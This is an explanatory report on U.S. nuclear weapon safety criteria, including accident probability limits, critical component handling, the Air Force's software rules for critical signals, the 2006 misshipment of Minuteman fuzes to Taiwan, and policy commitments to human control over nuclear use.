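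| Nuclear yield without the unique prearming, environmental or trajectory inputs | 1 in 1 billion | Per weapon, over its stockpile lifetime |
| Nuclear yield without the arming signal | 1 in 10,000 | Per prearming followed by deliberate launch or release |
| Nuclear yield in an abnormal environment without the unique inputs | 1 in 1 million | Per weapon, per exposure |

For intercontinental missiles, the arming limit applies after launch but before the missile releases its reentry vehicles.

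Whether a limit applies to each unlocking or to a whole lifetime matters as much as the probability it sets. If a crew unlocked a loaded weapon station ten times, the chance of an accidental release could reach about 1% without breaking the limit, while the chance for a locked station must stay below one in a million over its whole life. A lifetime limit also becomes stricter the longer a system stays in service. If the Air Force keeps a missile for 60 years instead of 30, the average risk allowed per year is halved.

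Most of the activation limits cover only normal environments. For fires, crashes and other abnormal environments, the manual requires protective features in the aircraft or missile but sets no limit on the probability that a function activates. The release limit also excludes cases where the aircraft breaks apart and the weapon falls off, as happened at Goldsboro. Today, such an accident would fall under the limit on nuclear yield in abnormal environments.

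The Department of Energy sets almost the same limits for the warhead itself, one in a billion per lifetime and one in a million per accident. It also sets a limit of one in a million for one-point safety.

These figures trace back to a policy review in the late 1960s, after bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain and Greenland. According to the National Security Archive, the review set the acceptable risk of accidental detonation at one in a million per year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. For exactly 10,000 weapons, that is one in 10 billion per weapon per year. Over 30 years in the stockpile, today's normal-environment limit would average one in 30 billion per weapon per year.

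### A force of 400 missiles

Suppose a force has 400 ground-launched missiles and that each is exactly at its limit. If *p* is the probability for one missile and the missiles fail independently, the probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰,

which is close to 400*p* when *p* is very small.

For an inadvertent programmed launch, *p* is one in a trillion, so the chance of one happening over the whole life of the force is about one in 2.5 billion. The corresponding chance for accidental ignition is one in 25,000. If each missile counts as one delivery vehicle, the chance of an inadvertent prearm signal somewhere in the force is about one in 2,500, and the chance of stray power or messages reaching at least one warhead is about 4%.

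If the military launched all 400 missiles, each with the maximum allowed 1-in-1,000 chance of a false navigation validation signal, the chance of at least one such signal would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. The manual does not make clear whether the limit already includes the chance that a missile goes off course. If it applies only to missiles that have gone off course, the real risk would be much lower.

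The limits seem strictest where a fault would do the most harm and the fewest barriers remain to stop it. A strong link should still block stray power at the warhead, and a false validation signal can matter only after someone has used the weapon. Nobody can recall a missile launched by accident, which probably explains why the limit for accidental launch is so low.

### What the numbers leave out

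The limits concern "faults and failures", so they do not cover deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed. The National Security Archive describes a safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, which found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a missile by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits. No part had to fail for this to happen, so counting failed parts would not have revealed the problem. The Navy had to make hardware and procedural changes that cost millions of dollars.

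The Air Force has numerical standards for unauthorized launch, which apply to the protection of launch and authorization codes, but designers have to request them from the Air Force Safety Center. A probability makes sense for someone guessing at random, but much less for an insider who steals the code, because the insider's success depends on skill, motives and opportunities. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows five attempts, a random guesser's chance of success is five in a million.

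The table of limits gives "not applicable" instead of a number for authorization. For aircraft, this is because evaluators must make the cautious assumption that someone has already activated the authorization device, so the rest of the system has to meet its limits without the device's protection. For ground-launched missiles, evaluators may count that protection if the user agrees to keep the device inactive until immediately before use. The 1994 manual required the device to meet "numerical standards for protection against unauthorized actions", so figures for deliberate attacks existed, but the public cannot check whether they are demanding enough.

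It is also hard to know whether a weapon meets the public limits. In the mid-1970s, a formal review of the stockpile found that nobody could predict the probability threshold for a nuclear detonation in certain abnormal environments, according to the National Security Archive. The analysts could not even show how unsafe a given weapon was. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, wrote in 2001 that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Demonstrating a limit of one in a trillion by testing alone would take an enormous number of trials.

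Software causes a different problem because its faults are systematic. Relays wear out at random, and engineers can estimate a failure rate from thousands of similar ones, whereas a programming error is present in every copy from the first day. Suppose a missile's software always miscalculates the missile's position when two sensor readings are exactly equal, and never otherwise. The probability of failure then depends on how often the readings match in service, which the designers may not know. Hardware can have systematic faults too, as the lanyards at Goldsboro did, but nearly all software faults are systematic.

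A shared fault also changes what a limit means for a whole force. In the earlier example, 400 independent missiles, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false validation signal, would have about a 33% chance of at least one. If the only cause were instead a single software fault with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of affecting every missile at once, the chance of any false signal would fall to 0.1%, but all 400 missiles would receive one if it happened. Both forces meet the limit and average 0.4 false signals, but the second carries a risk of a far larger disaster, and the manual's limits do not distinguish between them.

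The 1994 manual's long section on software set rules for structure and behavior but no failure probability. Under the current manual, every piece of "nuclear certified equipment" that interfaces with a critical function must be shown to meet the numerical limits, and the definition of that equipment includes related software. The manual does not explain how to calculate a program's failure probability, so examiners have no public method for applying the limits to software.

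### The case for keeping the limits

*The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1996) describes the four surety standards as qualitative and the numerical criteria as tools for design. On this view, designers use the limits to decide how much protection each function needs, and supporters can defend them without claiming that anyone can measure a probability of one in a trillion. The limits make it hard to justify a design with only one switch between a missile and an accidental launch, since no ordinary switch is reliable enough.

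Designers then try to reach the limits by combining simple barriers. The Sandia tutorial *Evolution of the Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Design Safety Principles* describes layers of safety features with independent causes of failure, which let engineers predictably assert that the whole system meets strict requirements. If three independent barriers each fail once in 10,000 lifetimes, the chance that all three fail in the same lifetime is one in a trillion. Testing a barrier to one in 10,000 is far easier than testing a system to one in a trillion.

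Another Sandia tutorial, *Evolution of U.S. Nuclear Safety Requirements and Related Safety Bases*, traces the move from standardized probabilities to "assured safety". Assured safety simplifies the argument by relying on a few design principles. One principle is to keep outside energy away from the parts that could cause a detonation, and another is to make the signal that operates those parts incompatible with anything an accident might produce. An examiner can then check whether a barrier exists and what would defeat it without first agreeing on a probability. The single-component and two-error rules can be checked in a similar way, as can the Energy Department's requirement for two independent positive measures.

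This is a good answer for random hardware failures, but it depends almost entirely on the barriers failing independently. If some common cause, such as a crash or a corrupted data file, has a one-in-100-million chance of defeating all three barriers together, the overall risk is at least 10,000 times the limit. The calculation would then be wrong even if each barrier passed every test. An expert panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, which reported to the 101st U.S. Congress, wanted more analysis but also thought the existing evidence needed work. It urged the weapons program to develop its databases and perform "credible safety analyses".

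For software, the argument works best when at least one barrier does not depend on the program. A mechanical lock that can hold a bomb against the full force of the release system will hold it whatever command the computer sends, provided the computer cannot also open the lock. An examiner can check directly whether it can, which is much easier than estimating how often the program will send the wrong command.

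### What has changed since 1994

The limits have barely changed in three decades, although the computers in weapon systems have changed a great deal. The limits used to be in a separate document, the U.S. Air Force's *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), and every probability in its two tables matches the current one.

The wording has changed more. In the 1994 table of critical functions, the heading above the numbers referred to the probability of "obtaining a nuclear yield". Taken literally, the one-in-a-trillion figure would have limited the chance that an accidental launch led to a nuclear explosion, rather than the chance of the launch itself. The accompanying text described the figures as limits on accidental activation, so the heading was probably a mistake. The current version removes the ambiguity by referring to the probability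 of faults that result in the event.

The single-component rule used to apply only before a function began, or while more than one event remained in the sequence. The current version drops this condition and adds the words "as outlined in Table 3.1", which refer to the numerical limits. A designer might argue that a single failure is now acceptable if its probability is low enough. A stricter examiner would reply that, on this reading, the rule adds nothing to the table. In 1994 the two-error rule covered authorization only for ground-launched missiles, but it now covers authorization for any nuclear weapon system.

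The sixth function has changed the most. In 1994 it was targeting, which was critical only for ground-launched missiles and included preparing, processing and transmitting the target data. Missiles also needed a "good guidance" signal before their warheads could arm, and the system had to withhold it if a final check showed that the weapon would land outside the target area. Targeting has since been replaced by navigation validation, which is more like that final check and also covers guided bombs.

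As a result, the status of software that prepares target data is less clear than in 1994, when such a program for a ground-launched missile was plainly part of a critical function. The program is not part of navigation validation as the manual now defines it, although an error in its output could make the final check compare the missile's path with the wrong target. But the manual's glossary still defines any function, circuit or activity that directly controls the targeting of a ground-launched system as "critical", and another paragraph still requires designers to prevent "erroneous targeting". A careful examiner would therefore treat the program as critical unless the Air Force Safety Center decided otherwise.

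## Designating critical components and tracing critical signals

After linking an item to a critical function, an examiner still has to find out whether the item is a critical component, because that status determines how people must store, guard and test it. The examiner also has to trace the signals that operate the function, because the software that can change those signals faces the strictest rules.

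### What counts as a critical component

In its 2020 surety instruction, the Department of the Air Force defines a component as critical if bypassing, activating or tampering with it could "result in, or contribute to" authorizing, prearming or arming a weapon, launching the platform that carries it, or using the weapon against anything other than an authorized target. The definition covers these events whether or not anyone intended them.

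A coded launch lock meets the definition even though it can only block a launch, because bypassing it would remove an obstacle to one. A lamp that shows the crew whether a weapon is safe is harder to classify. Tampering with it would not arm anything, but a crew that trusted a false "safe" light might fail to stop an arming sequence. The phrase "contribute to" has no stated limit and, read broadly enough, would cover the power supply of every computer on the aircraft, so someone has to decide how far it extends.

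The definition does not mention releasing a weapon from an aircraft, although release is a critical function. Read literally, it might therefore exclude the lock that holds a bomb on its rack. The lock would still need nuclear safety design certification, which the Air Force requires for critical components, for anything that connects directly to a weapon or a critical component, and for items whose failure could make it harder to monitor a weapon or command it to a safe state. The lamp would need certification for that last reason alone.

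### Who designates

The Department of Defense leaves designation to the military departments. Its 2014 manual requires them to write certification standards for critical components and extends the two-person rule to "certain designated components" that each department defines. The manual's glossary does not define "critical component", so the Navy may use different criteria from the other departments.

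In the Air Force, the program manager recommends items for designation as critical components, and the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, which conducts the safety studies, designates them. The Air Force Safety Center designates any components that the group has not, and the group reviews the center's choices. Under the 2014 manual, a department convenes a group for a particular study and disbands it after accepting its report, so the Safety Center probably makes the initial decision on a part added between studies. The National Security Agency can also request the designation for hardware and software that it produces.

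Each critical component needs nuclear certification and an entry in the Master Nuclear Certification List, which the Air Force treats as the only source for checking an item's status. These rules were once in a separate instruction, 91-105, which the 2020 instruction incorporated.

### Testing, custody and replacement

Design certification covers a type of part, so it cannot show that a particular copy works or that nobody has altered it since it left the factory. The Air Force therefore requires a check called OPCERT on each critical component before anyone installs it in an operational weapon system. The procedure must verify that the component works as certified and must address all credible threats. (In the same instruction, the full phrase "operational certification" refers instead to qualifying a command's personnel for the nuclear mission.) The program manager writes the OPCERT procedure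 for hardware, and the Safety Center approves it. For software components, the program must instead arrange one of two kinds of independent analysis, NSATE or NSCCA.

A component that has passed OPCERT must stay under two-person control or in approved storage. The storage can be a reinforced concrete vault or approved container inside a zone that nobody may enter alone. Every entrance needs either two padlocks that no single person can open or a lock with two separate combinations, and motion and door detectors must report to a remote room that is always staffed. The alternative is to seal the component with a tamper detection indicator, which the National Security Agency develops to show whether anyone has opened or activated it. The component and its shipping container carry a label, and the Defense Courier Service must transport the component.

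Some components need stricter handling because designers divided a launch function between them. Suppose enabling a missile requires two boxes. Two-person control would stop one technician from stealing both, but not two technicians working together. Under split handling, no individual or two-person team may have access to the whole function, so a second team has to handle the second box. Split knowledge applies the same principle to information such as codes.

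If two-person control lapses, OPCERT must be repeated. An improperly stored component must be decertified unless an investigation positively rules out tampering. A certified component must also be decertified if a technician connects it to uncertified equipment, such as an unapproved test set, even if the component still works perfectly.

When a unit takes a component out of service, it must remove the codes and classified material before it ends two-person control. Replacement parts go through OPCERT like the originals. If a unit removes and replaces part of an aircraft's nuclear system to fix a loading problem, it must recertify the whole aircraft for operation.

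### The seven critical signals

A command passing between computers needs different protection from a component that a guard can watch in a vault. Chapter 3 of Manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's software manual, requires the program office to trace each critical signal from start to finish.

The manual lists seven critical signals. Six correspond to the critical functions and originate from human intent, meaning the deliberate action of an authorized person. The seventh is the safing command, which returns a weapon to a safe state. The manual treats the human intent behind a safing command as implicit, so a computer may send one without waiting for the crew. The computer should do so when the crew withdraws its consent, when the system detects a failure that could affect critical signals, or when conditions change so that a detonation would no longer match the crew's intent.

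Software can therefore violate human intent by sending a command that nobody gave, or by failing to send a safing command when one is due. The Air Force's 2020 surety instruction defines a critical signal only as something that activates a critical function. The 2022 change to Manual 91-119 put more emphasis on the safing command, and an examiner who relied on the older definition could miss a failure to send it.

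The manual also partly answers the earlier question about software that prepares target data. It requires designers to protect target data as a critical signal, but it exempts aircraft mission planning software from certification because the operator establishes human intent by entering the data into the weapon system. It gives no such exemption for ground-launched missiles. The 2020 instruction treats target data from national command channels as valid when it arrives and requires the weapon system to protect it from then on. On this reading, software that corrupts correct target data after it arrives is a fault in the weapon system, but a wrong target chosen earlier is not.

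### Tracing a signal

A critical signal analysis must show the flow of each signal from human intent to activation, all the components in between, the effect each component could have on the signal, and the mechanisms that protect the signal. The table applies these four requirements to an invented aircraft in which two crew members consent to prearm a bomb.

| Component | What it could do to the signal | What protects the signal | Is it nuclear critical software? |
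|---|---|---|---|
| Two consent switches | Stick closed and report consent that nobody gave | Two people operate separate switches | No, the switches contain no software |
| Cockpit computer, which writes an encrypted command | Write a command without consent | A circuit blocks transmission until both switches close | Yes, it understands the command |
| Converter, which changes the command's digital format | Corrupt, repeat or lose the command | Encryption, and a check by the weapons computer | Depends on the impact test |
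| Weapons computer, which decrypts the command and sends the unique signal | Mistake another message for a prearm command | The interpreting program has its own memory | Yes, it understands the command |
| Strong link in the bomb | Open without the right pattern | Its design responds only to the unique signal | No, it is a physical device |

A wiring diagram may not show everything that can affect the signal. Suppose the weapons computer also runs a program that logs maintenance data. The program is not on the signal's path, but if it shares memory with the program that interprets commands, a faulty log entry could overwrite a command. The Air Force suggests putting such programs on separate single-core processors or using an operating system that strictly separates their memory. Running them on different cores of one processor generally does not isolate them, because the cores usually share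 some memory.

The program office must include the analysis in two documents whenever a project involves components on a signal's path or components that interface with them. The nuclear certification impact statement starts the certification process, and the nuclear surety evaluation later reports whether the design meets the criteria. The impact statement is due at least 45 days before the Air Force asks companies for proposals. The first analysis of a new system may therefore describe a design that no contractor has worked out in detail, and the office will have to revise it.

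Both versions must contain enough detail to show which signals a software update could affect. The manual also makes program offices responsible for designing the system so that components that affect critical signals need as few updates as possible. In the invented aircraft, keeping the maintenance log out of the weapons computer would be sensible, since engineers will probably want to change the log often.

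### The impact test

A place on the signal's path does not by itself make a component's software critical. Under Manual 91-119, a component has an impact on a critical signal only if it meets one of two conditions:

- Its designers gave it the ability to understand what the signal means.
- It can alter the signal in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or prevent the system from returning to a safe state. This condition does not apply if the receiver can verify the signal's integrity and validity, and the receiver should also be able to verify its source.

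The exception for verification appears only under the condition about altering a signal. A component that interprets a prearm command therefore seems to count as critical even if the next computer would detect any change to the command. The manual does not explain why, but a program that can recognize a valid command may also be able to generate one.

Nuclear critical software is any software component that can affect a critical signal or prevent a safing command from being transmitted. The second condition matters because software can block a message without interpreting or altering it.

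The manual gives the example of a converter that receives a prearm signal in one digital form and passes it on in another. The converter does not interpret the data, and encryption protects the signal, so the converter cannot meaningfully change the signal and has no safety impact on it.

Now suppose the designers remove the encryption and change nothing else. In a made-up code, 0101 means "hold" and 0100 means "prearm". A fault in the converter flips the last digit of a "hold" message. The converter still cannot interpret either message, but it has turned a harmless message into a prearm command, and the weapons computer cannot detect the error. The converter now has an impact, so its software is nuclear critical software. Its classification has changed without any change to its code, so a program office would need to repeat the analysis whenever it changes the protection around a component.

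The example also depends on the kind of encryption the designers use. A simple scheme can hide a message's meaning without revealing whether the message has been changed. The sender compares the message with a secret key of the same length, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. With the key 0011, the "hold" message 0101 becomes 0110. If the converter flips the last digit, the weapons computer receives 0111, applies the key and reads 0100, which is "prearm".

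Designers can solve this by having the sender attach a check value computed from the message and a secret key. Random corruption would have about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of passing a 64-bit check. The converter might also resend an old, genuine command, so the receiver needs a way to recognize repeats, perhaps from a number that increases with each message. The manual mentions neither technique here, but calls more generally for a receiver that can verify integrity and validity. An examiner should look for that ability rather than accept the word "encrypted".

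Verification by the weapons computer cannot recover a lost message. If the safing command travels only through the same converter and the converter freezes, the command never arrives. Because the converter can prevent the command's transmission, its software is nuclear critical. This is an inference from the definition, since the manual's example covers only a prearm signal. An examiner could clear a converter for the prearm signal and still have to classify it as critical because of the safing command.

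### The critical function matrix

An aircraft program also needs a simpler record, the critical function matrix, which lists the critical functions and shows whether hardware, software or both carry out each one. The matrix is part of a safety analysis report. A Department of Defense data item description, DI-NUOR-81405B, tells contractors what that report must contain. According to EverySpec's *Aircraft Nuclear Safety Analysis Report (NSAR)* (2015), an entry in an online library of standards, the report assesses safety features and procedures against the surety standards and Air Force criteria, and ties together the program's other safety analysis reports.

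For the invented aircraft, the entry for prearming would be "both", because the computers carry the command, and the switches and strong link are physical devices. If only a mechanical lever released the bomb, the entry for release would be "hardware". The examiner can tell from an entry of "software" or "both" that Manual 91-119 applies as well as the hardware criteria.

The matrix cannot show how well the hardware limits the software. If a computer commands the release of a bomb and a mechanical lock holds it in place, the entry is "both" whether or not the computer can also open the lock. The examiner needs the critical signal analysis to tell these two designs apart. The data item dates from February 2015, before the current design manuals, so a contractor should check that the matrix uses the current list of functions.

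### The fuzes sent to Taiwan

Every control on a component depends on people knowing what the component is. In 2006, the United States mistakenly sent Taiwan four parts from the nose of the Minuteman III missile. They were forward section assemblies for the Mk-12 reentry vehicle, which carries the warhead. The Arms Control Association describes them as battery-powered fuzes that send the warhead an electric signal at the right altitude above its target. Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne told reporters that they contained no nuclear material, according to CBS News.

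In March 2005, the Defense Logistics Agency shipped ten of the assemblies from its depot at Hill Air Force Base in Utah to F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, according to an official timeline reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Four containers later went from Warren to the Utah depot. The New York Sun's *Delivery of Missile Fuses to Taiwan Triggers Alarm* reports that they apparently ended up in an unclassified part of the warehouse.

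Admiral Kirkland Donald, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, led the official inquiry. He found that the depot had misidentified the classified assemblies and started shipping them on 1 August 2006 to fill an order for four helicopter batteries. Three arrived on 25 October and sat in a Taiwanese warehouse, and nobody recognized the mistake until March 2008, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

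Donald's report covered systemic problems and accountability as well as the shipment itself. Lewis writes in *Donald Report* that Defense Secretary Robert Gates held Wynne and the Air Force chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, accountable. The U.S. Air Force later took administrative action against 15 officers, including six generals, over deficiencies that Donald had identified, according to its *Air Force takes action against officers for Donald Report Deficiencies*.

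It is unclear whether the Air Force had designated these assemblies as critical components. The definition does not mention the fuze's signal, which comes after arming, although tampering with a fuze might still contribute to an earlier step. If the assemblies had been certified critical components under today's rules, a label on each container, two-person control and a special courier would have given several people a chance to notice the error. But once a warehouse records a missile part as a battery, its staff will follow the rules for batteries. A tamper seal would not have helped, because nobody needed to open the containers.

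Today's rules might have allowed much the same storage. The strict vault and courier requirements apply only to components that have passed OPCERT. A decertified component needs only storage that matches its security classification, and units must cover its critical component label. A spare part in a depot could therefore have fallen under the looser requirements. In addition, the 2020 instruction applies to Air Force personnel, but the Defense Logistics Agency ran the depot, so the Air Force would have needed a separate agreement to impose its rules there.

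A regular inventory that checked each part against its record could have found the loss much sooner. After the discovery, Gates ordered the Air Force and Navy to physically inventory all their nuclear and nuclear-associated material, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*. Wynne told reporters that a site inspection had found no indication of tampering. That finding would not be enough for a critical component to keep its certification under the current instruction, which requires an investigation to positively rule out tampering.

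## What software may not do

Software routinely carries the critical signals that ready a nuclear weapon for use. According to the Department of the Air Force's software manual, 91-119, weapon systems often pass these signals as calls between programs or as messages over digital buses, the shared lines that connect a system's computers. The manual covers any program that handles data to authorize, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon, which implies that the Air Force does not ban such programs.

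Under the standards, only a person may originate the intent to use a weapon, and the system may not contain certain information before the moment of use. Some physical barriers must also remain effective regardless of what a computer commands.

### Intent has to come from a person

The Department of the Air Force's hardware manual, 91-118, requires "unambiguous human intent" before anyone can reach the prearming or release function. An aircrew expresses this intent through nuclear consent, a deliberate action on a control. If an aircraft has several crew members, the consent controls must be physically separate and different people must operate them. If only one person will fly a multi-crew aircraft in combat, the unit may bypass the second control before takeoff, but the design must prevent anyone from starting the bypass in flight.

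A ground-launched missile may launch only when someone intentionally operates the authorization and launch control devices. No other system may authorize a launch, start a launch sequence or ignite the motor. A maintenance computer that could launch a missile would break this rule, but software inside the launch control devices would not.

Paragraph 8.11 of the software manual, "Human Intent", applies the principle to software. It tells designers to avoid systems in which someone must act to stop a signal. The manual's example is a system that automatically prearms a weapon unless the operator activates a switch. Such a system would prearm the bomb if the pilot fainted or was too busy with an engine fire to activate the switch.

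The sentence about such designs uses "should", so it is only advice, but two mandatory rules require most of what it advises. The hardware manual allows the prearm signal to start only from human intent, and paragraph 8.11 forbids software from assembling the unique signal except as a result of operator action.

Launch and release have stricter conditions because nobody can reverse them. Before software issues the final signal for either, it must receive two distinct human affirmations through controls that an operator cannot activate by accident. This rule does not require two people, so the pilot of a single-seat fighter could presumably give both affirmations.

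After those affirmations, the software may send the final signal automatically. The manual accepts two sequences: prearming and authorization, or prearming and either release or launch. Suppose a bomber crew enters the unlock code in flight and then consents to prearming. The software manual then allows the computer to choose the moment of release without anyone pressing a release button. If someone entered the code before the nuclear mission began, it does not count as an affirmation, and the crew has to command the release as well as consent to prearming.

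The hardware manual restricts this automation by requiring that consent still be present at the moment of release. If an aircraft can release several nuclear weapons, it also needs an input showing human intent for each target at the time of release. That input may not latch, meaning stay active after the crew stops giving it, unless the crew gives it after reaching a control point or region. A computer may therefore time a release precisely, but it should not be able to release weapons on a series of targets based on one consent given an hour earlier.

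Paragraph 8.11 also requires software to check that all preconditions are met before it starts or passes on a critical signal. If an operator makes an improper entry, the software must report it before any irreversible event occurs.

"Human intent" in these rules means an action, whether or not the person had good reasons for it. The definition seems to imply that a crew that consented to prearming because a screen falsely showed a valid order would satisfy paragraph 8.11. The authorization lock should still block the weapon, because the crew would not have the code. This matters for the political commitments discussed later, which also cover the quality of the information behind a decision.

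### Information the system may not hold

Before an emergency action message arrives, a ground-launched missile system must not contain enough information to generate a launch. The authorization information must come through secure command and control channels.

This restriction is stronger than the rules on intent, which depend on a program reading a switch or checking a precondition correctly. A program cannot send a code that it does not have, so the protection should hold even if a saboteur wrote the software.

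The manual does not define what counts as enough information, though much depends on it. Suppose a launch code has 20 digits and the system stores 19 of them. The stored digits alone cannot generate a launch, but a program could find the missing one in at most ten attempts. If eight digits were missing, it could need up to 100 million. A separate Air Force rule restricts guessing by limiting the number of attempts with incorrect codes.

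The unique signal may not be stored before the moment of use. Paragraph 8.11 extends this ban to source code and configuration files, which may not contain the signal's pattern in a directly usable form. After sending a unique signal or an authorization code, the software must overwrite every memory location that held it with an unrelated value, such as all ones. Ordinary deletion would not be enough, because it often marks the memory as free but leaves the old contents in place.

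Software may not repair a damaged unique signal or authorization code either. In the earlier example of a 20-event signal, only one of about a million possible patterns works. If a program corrected any pattern with a single wrong event, 21 patterns would work, and a random burst of electricity would have about a one-in-50,000 chance of producing one of them, instead of one in a million. If the program also corrected patterns with two wrong events, 211 would work, and the chance would be about one in 5,000.

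The manual exempts mathematically deterministic error correction, such as Reed-Solomon coding, in which the sender adds extra digits to the message and the receiver uses them to fix errors by a set rule. The manual does not explain the exemption, but the extra digits make the message longer, so a random burst is less likely to closely resemble the correct message.

### Barriers that hold against a command

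An aircraft's reversible in-flight lock is the mechanical lock that must hold a weapon even against the full force of the release system. A program can open this lock, since the software manual has rules for locks "under software control", but it cannot control the mechanical hold. An examiner who read only the hardware manual could miss that software can open the lock.

If software does control the lock, the crew must have a lock control separate from the release controls. The software must try to send a lock command whenever a failure or human action requires one, even if the lock is expected to close without it. The hardware manual also requires that the lock open only while nuclear consent is active and close again when the crew withdraws consent. Under the manual, ground personnel must be able to see that the lock is closed, and the crew must be warned if it changes state without a command.

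Software control makes the lock a weaker barrier. In a badly designed aircraft, one faulty program could open the lock and then command the release. The lock's control must be independent of the release system, so a designer would probably struggle to justify running both functions on the same processor.

Some older weapons, called "System 1" weapons, have a barrier that software cannot influence. They do not use MIL-STD-1760, the military's standard electrical interface between aircraft and the weapons they carry. Their prearm consent control must be hardwired and must interrupt power to the circuit that controls the strong link, so no computer command can power that circuit while the switch is open.

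This rule does not apply to newer weapons. Their aircraft may presumably carry the crew's consent as a digital message, in which case safety depends more on the unique signal and on programs interpreting the message correctly.

The Air Force does not say why it gives these jobs to hardware, but the Department of Energy's preference for passive over active safeguards in its own warhead work suggests a reason. Once closed, a mechanical lock holds without relying on a program to compute the right answer every time it runs.

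### One operator and the change from "or" to "and"

The hardware manual originally required missile systems to "preclude transmission of the authorization or launch command signal by any one system operator", but the September 2023 memorandum changed "or" to "and".

Under the original wording, no operator acting alone could send either signal. Read literally, the new wording forbids only designs that let one operator send both. A system that let one officer authorize a missile but required a second officer to launch it would violate the original rule but not the new one.

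The new text could also refer to a single message that both authorizes and launches, because "signal" is singular. That reading fits poorly with the rest of the manual, which requires separate unique signals for authorization and launch. The memorandum gives no reason for the change.

Even under the looser reading, one rogue officer should not be able to authorize a missile, because the two-error rule still applies until an authorized nuclear action begins. The looser reading would matter mainly after a valid order had arrived, when one officer might be able to send the authorization without a colleague. This is an inference from the two rules together.

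The memorandum probably lapsed in September 2024, which would have restored the stricter "or". A system in which no operator can send either signal alone meets both versions, so its designer does not need to know which one applies.

### Why software may make a weapon safe

Software may not begin the process of readying a weapon, but it may make one safe on its own, and in some circumstances it must. The software manual treats the two kinds of signal differently throughout:

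| | Signals that ready a weapon | Safing command |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A person's action | A person's action, or a fault that software detects |
| Human actions | Two before the final launch or release signal | One to withdraw intent, none after a fault |
| Speed | Not a safety concern | Ahead of every other type of message |
| Data left after use | Software must delete it | No duty to delete it |

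When an operator withdraws intent, the software must cancel the critical signals it has already issued and return to its earlier state. It must do this within the longest delay that operations allow or before the next irreversible event, such as release, whichever comes sooner.

An unrecoverable failure counts as an implied withdrawal of intent. Even the failure of a component that reads a switch can count, because the system can then no longer tell what the crew wants. The software must try to send a safing command even if the weapon is about to lose power.

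The hardware manual contains similar rules. When a missile system indicates an unsafe condition, it must automatically try to make the weapon safe and cut its power. If an aircraft's main power fails, a backup source must automatically provide a way to make the weapon safe and lock the release system. Before jettisoning a nuclear weapon, the aircraft must try to make it safe. But the manual also requires an operator to apply the safing power for safe-and-arm devices in air-launched missiles and bombs. This fits poorly with the other provisions, and the manual doesn't explain how it works with automatic safing.

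This asymmetry also appears outside nuclear weapons. *Software Systems Safety Design Guidelines and Recommendations* (Brown, 1989), a technical report for the US Navy, recommended that software make hardware safe whenever it detects unsafe conditions, and called for at least two independent controls on any potentially catastrophic function. It also described a Canadian nuclear power plant, then close to entering service, in which software would decide when to shut down the reaction. A mistaken shutdown would lose the operator some electricity, but a missed one could cause a disaster.

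The comparison works less well for a weapon meant to deter an attack. If a program wrongly detects a fault and makes a missile safe just after the President orders a launch, the missile fails at its purpose without breaching any of the four surety standards. An attacker could exploit the rule by imitating a fault, and a programming error could make every missile in the force safe at the same moment. The Air Force's public table of probability limits has no entry for false safing. At least in the public criteria, its designers seem to accept a weapon that sometimes fails to work in exchange for one that does not go off by mistake.

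After launch or release, the operator can no longer withdraw intent, and only the weapon's own systems can stop it from arming. If an error or reset compromises the data on the weapon's location or target, the software must invalidate the navigation information and inhibit arming. Software therefore makes one of the last decisions in the sequence, but that decision can only prevent a detonation that people have already ordered.

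### Political commitments to human control

Politicians have made several promises that resemble paragraph 8.11. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the promise much broader than the Air Force manuals, since it could cover the systems that warn the President of an attack. But a later administration can replace this policy. The review also does not specify what a person in the loop must do, or whether approving a computer's conclusion without checking it would be enough.

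In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and not legally binding. It also didn't define "control" or "decision", so it might allow a program that recommends a strike, or one that carries out a strike after a person orders it.

People who wanted such a statement regard it as a beginning. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks, calls it a valuable first step and says much work remains. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk discussion with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, also presents it as only the starting point.

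Congress included a commitment on AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Biden signed the act on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The Department of Defense had issued its surety instruction six days earlier, and the policy section of that instruction does not mention AI.

According to AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how weapon systems function or alter the validation of messages from commanders. It also preserves the principle of "positive human actions" in presidential decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes this as a requirement for positive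 human action in *executing* those decisions.

Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". The section's official title supports a weaker reading, because it calls the provision a "sense of Congress", a form that normally expresses an opinion and imposes no duty. The section also does not specify how many human actions are necessary or who must take them.

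Four hypothetical designs show how these texts differ. The entries are inferences from their wording, and no agency has published rulings on such cases.

| Design | Air Force manuals | 2022 review | Biden-Xi statement | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program advises the President to order a strike | Outside their scope | Needs a person in the loop | Allowed if the President decides | Probably allowed |
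| After the order, a program prearms a bomb unless the crew vetoes it | Forbidden | Probably contrary to it | Unclear | Contrary to the policy |
| After two human affirmations, a program times the release | Allowed, if consent is still present | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A program makes a weapon safe after a fault | Required | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

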